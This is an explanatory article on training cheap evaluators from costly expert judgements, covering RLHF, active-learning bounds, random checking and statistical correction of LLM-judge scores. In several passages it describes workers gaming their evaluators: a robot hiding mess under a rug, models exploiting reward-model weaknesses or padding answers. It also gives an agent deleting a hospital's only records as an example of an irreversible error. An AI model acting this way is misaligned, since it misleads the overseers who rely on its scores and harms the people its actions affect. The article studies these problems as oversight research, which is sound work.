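# Training cheap evaluators on expensive human judgements

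## What it means to train a cheap evaluator on costly judgements

Training a cheap evaluator on costly judgements is a way to measure or improve AI systems on work that only a skilled person can assess. A developer pays experts to judge a limited number of an AI system's outputs, trains an automated system to predict their judgements, and uses its predictions for all the other outputs. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots on people's preferences between answers.

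The *judge* is the costly source of verdicts, usually a human expert or a panel. The *evaluator* is the cheap automated system that predicts those verdicts, and the *worker* is the AI system whose outputs need judging. Some evaluators are *reward models*, which give each output a single number used to train the worker. Others are *LLM judges*, language models with instructions or extra training for grading. An LLM judge is an evaluator here despite its name, because its verdicts are useful only if they match those of the actual judge. *Distillation* means training the evaluator to reproduce the judge's verdicts, and *fidelity* is how closely the two agree on the cases that matter.

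### More verdicts than experts can give

In reinforcement learning, a worker produces an output, receives a reward for it, and shifts towards the kind of output that earned high rewards. This takes many repetitions. Ye and Benton (2026) trained two language models directly on a judge's scores in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, to find out how far such training could go. They used on the order of 100,000 scored outputs, each a short story or a research plan of about 1,000 words. This was feasible only because the judge was a *simulated judge*, a stronger language model standing in for the human expert.

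Suppose a worker will produce one million outputs during training and an expert charges $50 to assess one. Having the expert assess them all would cost $50 million. The developer could instead buy 5,000 judgements for $250,000, train an evaluator on them, and run it on all one million outputs for $1,000, at $0.001 a call. The total would be $251,000, about 0.5% of the cost of having the expert assess everything. Almost all of that still goes to the expert, so any large further saving has to come from buying fewer judgements or learning more from each one.

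It is unclear whether 5,000 verdicts would be enough. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a study of grading educational text, trained a small language model on pairwise comparisons and measured its prediction error on comparisons held back from training. The error fell from 0.307 with 20,000 comparisons to 0.245 with 200,000, then stayed flat up to 400,000. A language model supplied those labels; buying 200,000 from an expert at $50 each would cost $10 million. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) calibrated an LLM judge of news sources on only about 230 expert-labelled items. However, the researchers started from a capable model, and they first spent several hundred hours interviewing experts across all their subject areas and wrote the experts' standards into the system. The number of verdicts a developer needs seems to depend heavily on what the evaluator can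 do before it receives any, and on how much time experts have spent explaining the standard.

AI safety researchers treat this shortage as a problem of *scalable oversight*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. The real aim is something like "a user who inspected the office for a few hours would be happy with it", but nobody can spend hours on every training example. The developer therefore uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under the rug.

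"Scalable oversight" can also mean supervising systems that may outperform people at the task, where even an expert with unlimited time might judge wrongly. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses the term this way. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central case is one where a person could assess any single action given enough time, but no project can pay for that much time on every action. A cheap evaluator addresses the cost, but it doesn't by itself help with outputs the judge misunderstands, because an evaluator trained on mistaken verdicts learns to predict the mistakes. The approach assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

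### The loop

The method runs as a cycle:

1. The worker produces a batch of outputs, and the developer picks some of them for judging.
2. The judge gives verdicts: scores, written criticism, or a choice between two outputs.
3. The developer fits the evaluator to the verdicts collected so far.
4. The evaluator scores a much larger number of outputs. The developer either reports these scores as a measurement or uses them as rewards to train the worker.
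5. The worker, if training has changed it, produces outputs of a new kind, and the cycle starts again.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the worker trains on the current reward model while people compare pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and the reward model trains on their answers. Ye and Benton's procedure alternates between training and consulting the judge. In one version, they train for 50 steps, then collect 100 verdicts to check whether the judge's opinion of the outputs has fallen. If it has, they go back to the judge to get a better evaluator.

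A choice between two outputs contains no number, so the developer needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If the evaluator gives outputs $A$ and $B$ the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

With $r_A = 2$ and $r_B = 1$, this comes to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Elo ratings in chess similarly turn a gap in points into a chance of winning. To fit the evaluator, the developer penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's choice. For this pair, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose $A$ and 1.31 if the judge chose $B$. The developer then adjusts the evaluator to reduce the total penalty over all pairs.

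Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. An evaluator trained on comparisons can rank two legal memos, but the ranking does not show whether the better one is fit to send. The plain formula also implies that judges almost never make mistakes when the gap in quality is large. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

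### Three economies

Paul Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, contrasts training on human verdicts with image recognition, where a photograph labelled "cat" can train any number of systems. A verdict on one system's answer is much less useful for training another system that writes different answers, and it becomes less useful for the first system too as training changes what that system writes. Developers therefore have to keep buying new verdicts, and ten rounds of 5,000 would cost $2.5 million at the prices above.

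The essay proposes three ways to rely on fewer ratings from the judge. The first is to train an evaluator, alongside the worker, to predict those ratings. Christiano called this straightforward but suspected that making it work well would be hard. He left open whether the evaluator should score outputs or compare them, though he saw one advantage in comparisons. "Better than" keeps its meaning as the worker improves, while a score of seven out of ten needs constant readjustment. The second, *active learning*, sends the judge the cases whose verdicts should be most informative. The third, *semi-supervised learning*, also uses the plentiful cases that nobody has judged.

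Amodei and colleagues apply this last idea to reinforcement learning. In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the worker sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task), but its performance on all of them counts. In the budget example, the labelled fraction is 0.5%. The rewards may appear on a random subset of episodes, or the worker may request them where they would help most. As a baseline, the worker can learn from the labelled episodes alone, but this is generally very slow. The hope is that it can learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label, for instance by training a predictor to fill in the missing rewards. The cleaning robot might learn that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a long inspection, and later that a check for visible dirt takes even less effort and is nearly as good. It would also have to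 learn when these shortcuts stop working.

### Measuring a worker and training one

Goldfarb and colleagues use their evaluators to measure how well language models choose sources and stay neutral when answering questions about the news. Ye and Benton use theirs to train models. An evaluator can be good enough for measurement and still work poorly for training.

Suppose a worker writes 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are good. The evaluator passes all 10, and wrongly passes 1% of the 990 bad ones, which is about 10 more. It therefore estimates that 2% of the outputs are good when the true share is 1%, an error that is tolerable for many purposes. But if the developer trains the worker to imitate the 20 outputs that passed, half of the examples are bad, and the next batch will contain more of the kinds of bad output that the evaluator wrongly passes. Liu and colleagues describe workers that drift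 away from their earlier behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers commonly guard against this by penalising the worker for moving too far from that behaviour. *Overoptimisation* occurs when a developer trains a worker so hard to raise the evaluator's score that the judge's opinion of the outputs falls.

Measurement avoids this problem only while nobody trains on the test. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but keep their test questions private so that vendors cannot tune their models to the questions.

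### What the evaluator has not learned

*On-policy* data come from the current worker's outputs (a worker's "policy" is its way of choosing what to do). Fresh on-policy verdicts matter because they cover the kind of output the evaluator will have to score next, but they have to arrive in time. Shlegeris separates throughput, the number of labels a budget can buy, from latency, the delay before they come back. If a panel takes three weeks to return its verdicts, training may already have replaced the worker it judged.

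Which outputs to send for human judgement depends on why the evaluator's prediction is uncertain. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more labels would remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however many labels the developer collects, because judges disagree with each other or waver. If an evaluator predicts a 50% chance that a clinician will approve a medical summary, the developer can compare five evaluators trained on different samples of the same verdicts. If all five predict 50%, clinicians probably do split on summaries like this, and another verdict would add little information. If they predict 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but another verdict would help because the evaluators disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement within such an ensemble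 and aleatoric uncertainty from disagreement among human annotators.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the chosen model, and that a change of context can turn one kind into the other. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models, assumes by convention that all the randomness is in the judge's choice, as in Bradley–Terry, so any remaining doubt about the reward itself counts as epistemic. Other models also include randomness in the reward.

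*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that more labels of the same sort may also fail to remove epistemic uncertainty. If a worker's correct answers are always long and its wrong answers are always short, no number of verdicts on them will show whether the judge is rewarding correctness or length. A verdict on a single short, correct answer from another source might. An evaluator trained only on this on-policy data would be vulnerable to a worker that learns to pad its answers.

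### Three sources of drift

*Drift* is loss of fidelity over time. It can start when the worker's outputs become unlike those the evaluator learned from. Amodei and colleagues warn that machine learning systems in this situation are often both wrong and confident, so the failure can go unnoticed.

It can also start with the judge, when experts grow stricter, notice a class of error they used to miss, or leave the panel. Goldfarb and colleagues revised their written standards wherever experts persistently disagreed, then froze them before tuning the evaluator to match the labels, so that the labels were never changed to fit the evaluator.

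Finally, the evaluator may change because the developer refits it or replaces its underlying language model. The worker's target then changes too. Christiano and colleagues chose their training algorithms partly for robustness to a changing reward function.

The standard check is a *gold set*, a held-out collection of cases with trusted expert labels. If the evaluator has got worse at those cases, its agreement with the gold set drops. But agreement can stay high if the worker has changed, because the gold set contains old outputs, or if the experts have changed their minds, because the labels are old. Detecting these changes requires paying experts to judge new outputs or to judge old ones again. Goldfarb and colleagues compromise by trying to keep 65% of their test questions fixed, for comparison over time, and refreshing the rest.

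### Kinds of evidence

Every check of how well the evaluator matches human judgement requires more of the human judgements that the evaluator was supposed to reduce the need for. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this, and how useful their results are depends on where the judge's verdicts came from.

Mathematical work needs no verdicts. It makes assumptions about how the judge and evaluator behave and proves what follows, such as what a developer can guarantee by checking decisions at random. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, and no proof can establish that a given panel of doctors satisfies them. Statistical correction uses a modest sample of real verdicts to estimate the error in the evaluator's average. This can support a sound claim about a worker's overall quality, but it doesn't make the score on any single output more reliable.

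In a simulation, a large model or a known reward function serves as the judge. The researcher has the judge's verdict on every case and can examine in detail where the evaluator departs from it, but people may not err in the way the simulated judge does. Experiments with human judges avoid this problem but usually collect far fewer verdicts. When the judges cannot fully assess a task, the experimenter needs a better-informed source of truth; Anthropic proposes using tasks at which specialists succeed and unaided non-specialists fail. Comparing a finished evaluator with an expert panel measures fidelity directly, but only on one set of cases at one time. Evaluators in daily use provide evidence about drift over months, but seldom with the controls needed to identify its cause.

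Results obtained with simulated judgements may not hold with human ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a method for choosing which comparisons to have judged. When a known reward function supplied the judgements, the method matched or beat its rivals on most of 12 benchmark tasks. With crowd-sourced human labels, none of the methods did better by choosing its comparisons than by taking them at random. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the method was built for a single judge, and a crowd does not have one consistent set of preferences.

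## Mathematical results on choosing which judgements to buy

### A judge who never errs

In the simplest problem that theorists study, choosing which cases the expert judges greatly reduces the number of verdicts needed. Suppose each output has a value between 0 and 1, such as the share of its claims that carry a correct citation, and these values are spread evenly across the range. The expert accepts every output above some cut-off and rejects every output below it, so the evaluator only has to learn the cut-off. Its error, ε, is the share of outputs between its estimate and the true cut-off.

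If the developer buys verdicts on $n$ random outputs, the nearest accepted and rejected ones will typically lie about $1/n$ from the cut-off, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 verdicts. Binary search needs about ten. The developer first asks about an output at 0.5. If the expert accepts it, the cut-off must be lower, and the next question is about an output at 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024. At $50 a verdict, this costs $500 instead of $50,000. The number of verdicts a method needs to reach a given error $\varepsilon$ is its *label complexity*. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that for this problem it is at least order $1/\varepsilon$ when outputs are chosen at random and order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with binary search.

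Binary search is slow because each question depends on the previous answer. With a panel that takes three weeks to reply, ten questions take thirty weeks, while the 1,000 random outputs could all be sent on the first day. The number of verdicts binary search saves also depends on the judge's rule. Suppose the expert accepts everything except outputs in a narrow band containing one output in 1,000. An acceptance at 0.5 then doesn't show whether the band lies above or below 0.5, so the developer can't rule out either half. Finding one rejection may take on the order of 1,000 verdicts.

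### What noise costs

Real judges are inconsistent, and a simple evaluator may be unable to reproduce even a consistent judge's judgements. Let ν be the lowest error rate that any evaluator in the chosen family can reach. In the *agnostic* setting, ν may be above zero, and the aim is to find an evaluator with an error rate of at most ν + ε.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened an earlier result by Kääriäinen to show that, in the worst case, any method of choosing cases needs at least the order of

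$$\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

verdicts. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of evaluators is: it is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible combination. For random labels, the corresponding bound is $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$. Take $d = 1$, as for a single cut-off, with ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. Ignoring constants, random labelling now needs 100,000 verdicts instead of 1,000, and the best choice of cases needs 10,000 instead of 10. The advantage has shrunk from a hundredfold to tenfold. It also stops growing: without noise, the ratio rises without limit as the developer demands more accuracy, but with noise it stays near 1/ν.

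The proof uses a deliberately hard problem. With the same numbers, about 80% of outputs are of one kind, which the judge always accepts. The other 20% fall into several kinds, and the judge accepts either 51% or 49% of each. Finding out which way the judge leans on one of these kinds takes on the order of 10,000 verdicts, because each verdict is nearly a fair coin toss. Choosing cases cleverly avoids buying verdicts on the easy 80%, which saves a factor of about five, but it cannot make each verdict on the hard kinds more informative.

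Those verdicts improve accuracy very little. An evaluator that got every near-even split wrong would have an error of 10.4%, compared with the best possible 10%. If a developer accepts an error of 15%, ε = 0.05 and $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ is only 4. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) reports that the early algorithm A² achieved its exponential saving in this low-accuracy regime, on simple problems including cut-offs on a line.

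The kind of noise matters as much as the amount. Suppose each expert errs independently 10% of the time, however close the case is to the cut-off. The developer can put each binary-search question to nine experts and take the majority verdict, which will be wrong less than once in 1,000 questions. Ten questions, or ninety verdicts, then find the cut-off to within 0.001 with about 99% probability. This is an example of *Massart noise*, in which the chance of a wrong verdict stays clearly below one half on every case. *Interactive Machine Learning* reports that exponential gains typically appear only under such favourable noise and for relatively simple families of evaluators. Second opinions are therefore useful when experts make occasional slips, but poor value when experts are split 51 to 49.

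Theorists have also found methods that come close to these limits. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) proves an upper bound of the order of

$$\left(\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + d\ln^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem, and ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. The second term resembles the cost of binary search, and the first is the cost of noise. In earlier general analyses, extra factors of this sort could cancel the advantage over random labels. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removes them from the leading term, so that every family of evaluators benefits, by a factor proportional to ν. These are guarantees for the worst distribution of cases. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) instead compares its algorithm with the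 optimal one, and shows that it needs more queries by at most a factor of order $\log|H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate evaluators.

### Correcting for the choice

Buying verdicts only on difficult outputs produces an unrepresentative sample, and an evaluator fitted to that sample can learn the wrong rule. Some early active-learning algorithms might never find the best evaluator in their family, even with an unlimited budget. Beygelzimer and colleagues fix this by making the choice random. They send each output to the judge with some probability $p$ and weight any resulting verdict by $1/p$. A verdict bought with a 10% chance counts ten times because it also represents nine similar outputs that the judge never saw. On average, the weighted total equals the total the developer would have computed from verdicts on every output.

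The algorithm sets $p$ by keeping a list of candidate evaluators that have done well so far and measuring how far apart their losses on the new output could be. If the candidates agree, there is little reason to pay for a verdict. In a test on handwritten digits, one version matched ordinary training with less than a third of the labels. The general proof that the method converges requires a minimum value for $p$, so that every output has some chance of being judged. The worst-case guarantee is loose. With a minimum of 10%, the number of labels could be 200 times what ordinary training needs.

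### Choosing comparisons

For preference judgements, the developer must choose which *pairs* of outputs to send to the judge. The theory usually assumes that a language model has already turned each output $A$ into a list of numbers $\phi(A)$, its *features*, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top\phi(A)$. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that the judge prefers $A$ to $B$ then depends only on $z^\top\theta$, where $z = \phi(A)-\phi(B)$. Fitting the evaluator is then a logistic regression on the feature differences, as Liu and colleagues note.

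After each round, the developer can add up what the comparisons so far have revealed about θ in an information matrix:

$$H = \sum_s w_s\, z_s z_s^\top, \qquad w_s = p_s(1-p_s),$$

where $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first output in pair $s$. A near-tie has a weight close to 0.25, and a foregone conclusion has a weight close to zero. Selection by *confidence width* sends the pair whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain:

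$$\text{choose } z \text{ to maximise } \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

*D-optimal design* aims to shrink the overall region of plausible values of θ. It sends the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, and a standard identity shows how closely this resembles the width rule:

$$\det(H + w\,zz^\top) = \det(H)\,\bigl(1 + w\, z^\top H^{-1} z\bigr).$$

The D-optimal rule therefore maximises the squared width times the weight $w$, which tilts it towards close comparisons.

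Suppose there are two features, and the judge has compared 100 near-tied pairs that differ only in the first feature and four that differ only in the second. Then $H$ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal. A new pair one unit apart in the first feature has a width of 0.2, and a pair one unit apart in the second has a width of 1. If both new pairs look like near-ties, adding the first would raise the determinant from 25 to 25.25, and adding the second instead would raise it to 31.25. Both rules choose the second pair.

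Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that rules like these take too little account of where the uncertain range lies. Suppose an evaluator estimates the reward difference as 3, give or take 2, for one pair of outputs and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. The first range is entirely above zero, so the judge's preference is already clear, but the second includes zero, so either output could be preferred. The width rule still picks the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of *width minus the size of the estimate*. This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so it picks the second.

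They show how much this can matter with an artificial problem of $d$ pairs, each testing a different feature. The true reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number, ε. The width rule spreads verdicts almost evenly, so it keeps buying verdicts on the easy pairs until the hard one is settled, and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ verdicts in total. The greedy rule stops buying verdicts on a pair once the answer is clear, and needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the width rule needs about 10,000 verdicts and the greedy rule about 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

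### A bound that adapts to the problem

Zhao and Jun's main result is a label bound for a more elaborate algorithm. Its goal is to predict the judge's preferred output correctly in every pair of a fixed pool, with high probability. The difficulty of a particular pool is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2},$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the judge's true feature weights, λ says what share of the budget each pair receives, and $H(\lambda)$ is the average information per verdict under that split. The numerator is the squared width and the denominator is the squared reward difference, so the bound describes the best budget for the hardest pair. Halving every reward difference roughly quadruples $\rho^*$. The number of verdicts needed is at most of order $\rho^*$, times logarithmic factors, plus some terms for getting started.

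Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound, which shows that the $\rho^*$ term is close to the best possible when no preference is too lopsided. If the largest reward difference is 2, so that the judge prefers the better output at most 88% of the time, $\rho^*$ is at most about 1.2 times the quantity in the lower bound. If the largest difference is 6, $\rho^*$ could be about 50 times that quantity.

For 15 features and 100 pairs, the formula's start-up terms require more than three million verdicts in the warm-up phase alone. Zhao and Jun used 75 in their simulated test at that size, with a modified version of the algorithm. The number of warm-up verdicts required grows with the square of the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for which the formula would require more than 200 billion verdicts. The theory is more useful for deciding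 which comparisons to prefer than for setting a budget.

It also rests on strong assumptions:

- The judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a reward that is linear in the features.
- No pair in the pool is an exact tie.
- The judge can answer the same comparison many times, with fresh and independent noise each time.
- The developer knows in advance how lopsided the most lopsided preference is, or at least a limit on it.
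- The features stay frozen while the evaluator learns.

The ban on ties points to a weakness in the goal of ordering every pair correctly. If the rewards of two memos differ by only 0.01, finding out which one the judge prefers takes on the order of 10,000 verdicts or more, although sending the worse memo would do almost no harm. An evaluator that orders every pair correctly can also misjudge how much better one output is than another, which affects the rewards a worker receives in training. Zhao and Jun leave open how an evaluator's accuracy affects the model trained on it.

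Repeating questions is also a problem when people answer them. An expert who sees the same two memos again will probably remember the earlier answer, and a different expert may have different preferences. The algorithm relies heavily on repetition, and buys every comparison a second time after finishing its search. It does this because its confidence bound is valid only if the choice of comparisons did not depend on the answers used to fit the evaluator. The answers collected during the search don't meet this condition, because the algorithm used earlier answers to choose later comparisons.

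Learned features break the guarantee for a similar reason. In their tests on real preference data, Zhao and Jun kept a small Gemma 2 language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top. But developers often train the whole reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain. Every update then changes $\phi(A)$, so the matrix $H$ describes past comparisons using outdated features. The developer can recompute $H$ with the new features, but the judge's answers helped to shape those features, so the comparisons are no longer independent of the answers in the way the proof requires. Developers usually use disagreement among several fine-tuned evaluators instead, which has no comparable guarantee and can be a poor guide to the evaluators' actual errors.

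Freezing the features avoids this problem, but the frozen features may omit something the expert considers. If a clinician cares about a drug interaction that the features do not represent, no choice of θ will reproduce the clinician's verdicts, and more data will narrow the calculated range of uncertainty around a wrong answer.

### Checking at random

Random checking needs no estimate of what the evaluator does not know. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposes that a system consult a person with a very small probability each time it is about to act. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. He calls this *counterfactual oversight*.

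Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the same idea as a way to collect labels. After the system makes a decision, a random draw determines whether the judge will label that case. The labelled cases become new training data while the system remains in use. As long as the system cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and those it handles unsupervised, so if it behaves well on the training cases, it must also behave well on the rest. An evaluator trained this way also keeps receiving verdicts on the current worker's outputs, so it can follow changes in the worker or in the judge's standard.

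This guarantee is about typical behaviour, and a rare error can last a long time. If each decision has a 1% chance of being judged, a given kind of error will occur about 100 times on average before the judge first sees it. It has a 37% chance of going unjudged through its first 100 occurrences and a 5% chance of going unjudged through 300. The system then has to learn the right general lesson from one example.

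When single errors are tolerable, the developer can treat the delay as a cost and trade it against the cost of checking. Suppose a system makes $N$ decisions, there are $k$ kinds of error, each occurrence costs $c$ dollars, and one verdict is enough to correct each kind. With a checking probability $q$ and verdicts at $50, the expected total is at most about

$$50\,qN + \frac{kc}{q}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad q = \sqrt{\frac{kc}{50N}}.$$

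For a million decisions, 20 kinds of error and a cost of $10 per error, the best checking rate is 0.2%. Each kind of error will occur about 500 times before anyone notices it. The total cost is $200,000, including $100,000 for the checks, compared with $50 million for having the expert judge everything.

If one error costs $10 million, the same formula gives a probability of 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the developer should check every decision. Even that would not be enough if the verdicts arrived after the decisions had taken effect. If an agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its patient records, labelling that case afterwards can only prevent the next such error. For errors like this, the judge has to approve the action before it happens, which brings back the cost and delay that the evaluator was meant to remove. The developer could limit approval to dangerous actions, but this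 requires a reliable way to recognise them.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' weights let the developer combine random checking with deliberate selection by checking suspicious cases often and ordinary ones rarely, without biasing the training data. The minimum value of $p$ then determines how long an error can last among cases that nobody suspects. If that minimum is 0.1%, an unsuspected kind of error will occur about 1,000 times on average before its first check.

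### Rare departures from the judge

Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* examines whether a developer can do better by using the predictor to choose which questions a person answers. In Christiano's version, a system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if any prediction falls short of acceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

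Random checking is impractical here because only one verdict is available each day. If the predictor makes a serious error on one question a day, a random check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding that day's error. The average wait to find one would be about 274 years, and a serious error would go undetected every day until then. Finding the narrow band on the line poses the same difficulty.

The problem is easier if the developer has several predictors and knows that one is good, but not which one. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* describes Christiano's approach, which is to ask the person questions on which the predictors disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 predictors and the good one always matches the person's answer exactly. Each such question eliminates at least one bad predictor, so 999 questions are always enough. If each answer eliminated half of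 the remaining predictors, ten would be enough. When all the remaining predictors agree, their answer must be right, because the good one is among them. The developer can compare the predictors on all 100,000 questions without using any of the person's time.

The predictors may give probabilities instead of definite answers. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a learner that answers when all the predictors with good records are within a small distance of each other, and otherwise abstains and consults the person. It then scores the predictors on their forecasts. This would also help with irreversible errors, since the learner asks before committing to an answer. However, it is hard to prove that such a learner will eventually stop asking, except when the predictors are linear or form a small finite set, and such predictors are much simpler than a modern language model.

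The developer can see an *opaque* predictor's answers but not the rival hypotheses behind them. One could try to infer them by supposing that the person gave a particular answer to one question, updating the predictor on it, and seeing which of its other answers changed. A question whose answer would change many others is a good one to ask. Testing 100,000 candidate questions against 100,000 predictions each day would take at least 10 billion predictions, which would cost $10 million at $0.001 each, not counting the updates.

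Even this would find only the alternatives that the predictor has not ruled out. A trained neural network usually has a single set of weights, so it may be confidently wrong, with no sign that another rule fitted the same verdicts. Training several networks from different starting points may reveal some of the other rules. But if they have all learned that the judge likes long answers, they will all reject a short correct one, and a search for disagreement will never send it to the judge.

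## Statistical results on correcting a cheap evaluator with a few costly judgements

Comparing evaluators won't reveal a mistake they all share, but a random sample of expert verdicts can measure how far the mistake shifts their average score. Suppose a developer runs an evaluator on 100,000 of a worker's outputs and it passes 62% of them. The developer wants to know what share of all the outputs experts would pass, but experts have judged only 300. The evaluator's pass rate isn't enough to work this out, because a perfect evaluator would pass 62% of outputs from a worker that succeeds 62% of the time, but an error-prone evaluator could pass the same share from a worse worker.

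### Correcting for error rates

An evaluator that passes or fails each output can make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of good outputs that it passes. Its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the pass rate $p$ combines the good outputs that the evaluator rightly passes with the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

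$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With $p = 0.62$, $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the formula gives 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53, so the raw figure was nine points too high. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

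The raw pass rate can also be too low. With these error rates it averages 0.3 + 0.6θ, which is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when θ is above it. It understates improvements too, so a worker that goes from 50% to 60% good outputs appears to go from 60% to 66%.

The denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with quality. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the other numbers, and the developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from expert labels. If cheap scores are unlimited, and experts have found $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad outputs in the labelled sample, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

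$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

In the example, 300 randomly chosen outputs would include about 160 good ones and 140 bad ones, and the 95% margin of error would be 7.2 percentage points. If the developer ignored the evaluator and reported the share of the 300 that the experts passed, the margin would be 5.6 points. Using the evaluator's scores makes the estimate less precise here because the formula uses the expert labels only to estimate the evaluator's error rates, and ignores their direct evidence of how often the worker succeeds.

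Lee and colleagues work out the values of θ, $q_0$ and $q_1$ for which their method beats human labels alone. They also improve its precision by choosing how many good and bad outputs to label. The developer starts with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then adds more of whichever kind contributes more to the variance. If only 10% of the worker's outputs were good, the formula implies that about 93% of the labelled cases should be bad, and the interval would be about a quarter narrower than with an even split. Choosing the mix requires a way to find good and bad cases before the expert has judged them.

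### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the expert labels differently. Suppose that among the 300 labelled outputs, the evaluator passes 63% and the experts pass 52%. The evaluator is 11 points too generous on this sample, so the developer subtracts 11 points from its 62% on the full set and reports 51%. In symbols, with $s$ for the expert's verdict and $\tilde{s}$ for the evaluator's,

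$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

The first term estimates the evaluator's average verdict, and the second estimates the average gap between expert and evaluator. Their expected sum is the true θ however bad the evaluator is, so the method needs no assumptions about how the evaluator works.

A poor evaluator can still add noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight, λ, which sets how much the cheap scores count:

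$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{s}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\bar{\tilde{s}}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\tilde{s}}_{\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

The formula gives the experts' 52% when λ = 0 and the 51% above when λ = 1. The bracketed term is the difference between the evaluator's pass rate on all outputs, 62%, and its pass rate on the labelled ones, 63%. The labelled sample seems to be slightly better than average, so the method lowers the experts' figure slightly.

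With unlimited cheap scores, the variance is $\text{Var}(s - \lambda\tilde{s})/n$. The value of λ that makes this smallest is the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the evaluator's, as in an ordinary regression, and it leaves

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the evaluator's. At ρ = 0.7, the variance falls to 51% of what the expert labels would give alone, so 300 labels are worth 300/0.51, or about 588. At $50 each, the extra 288 would have cost $14,400.

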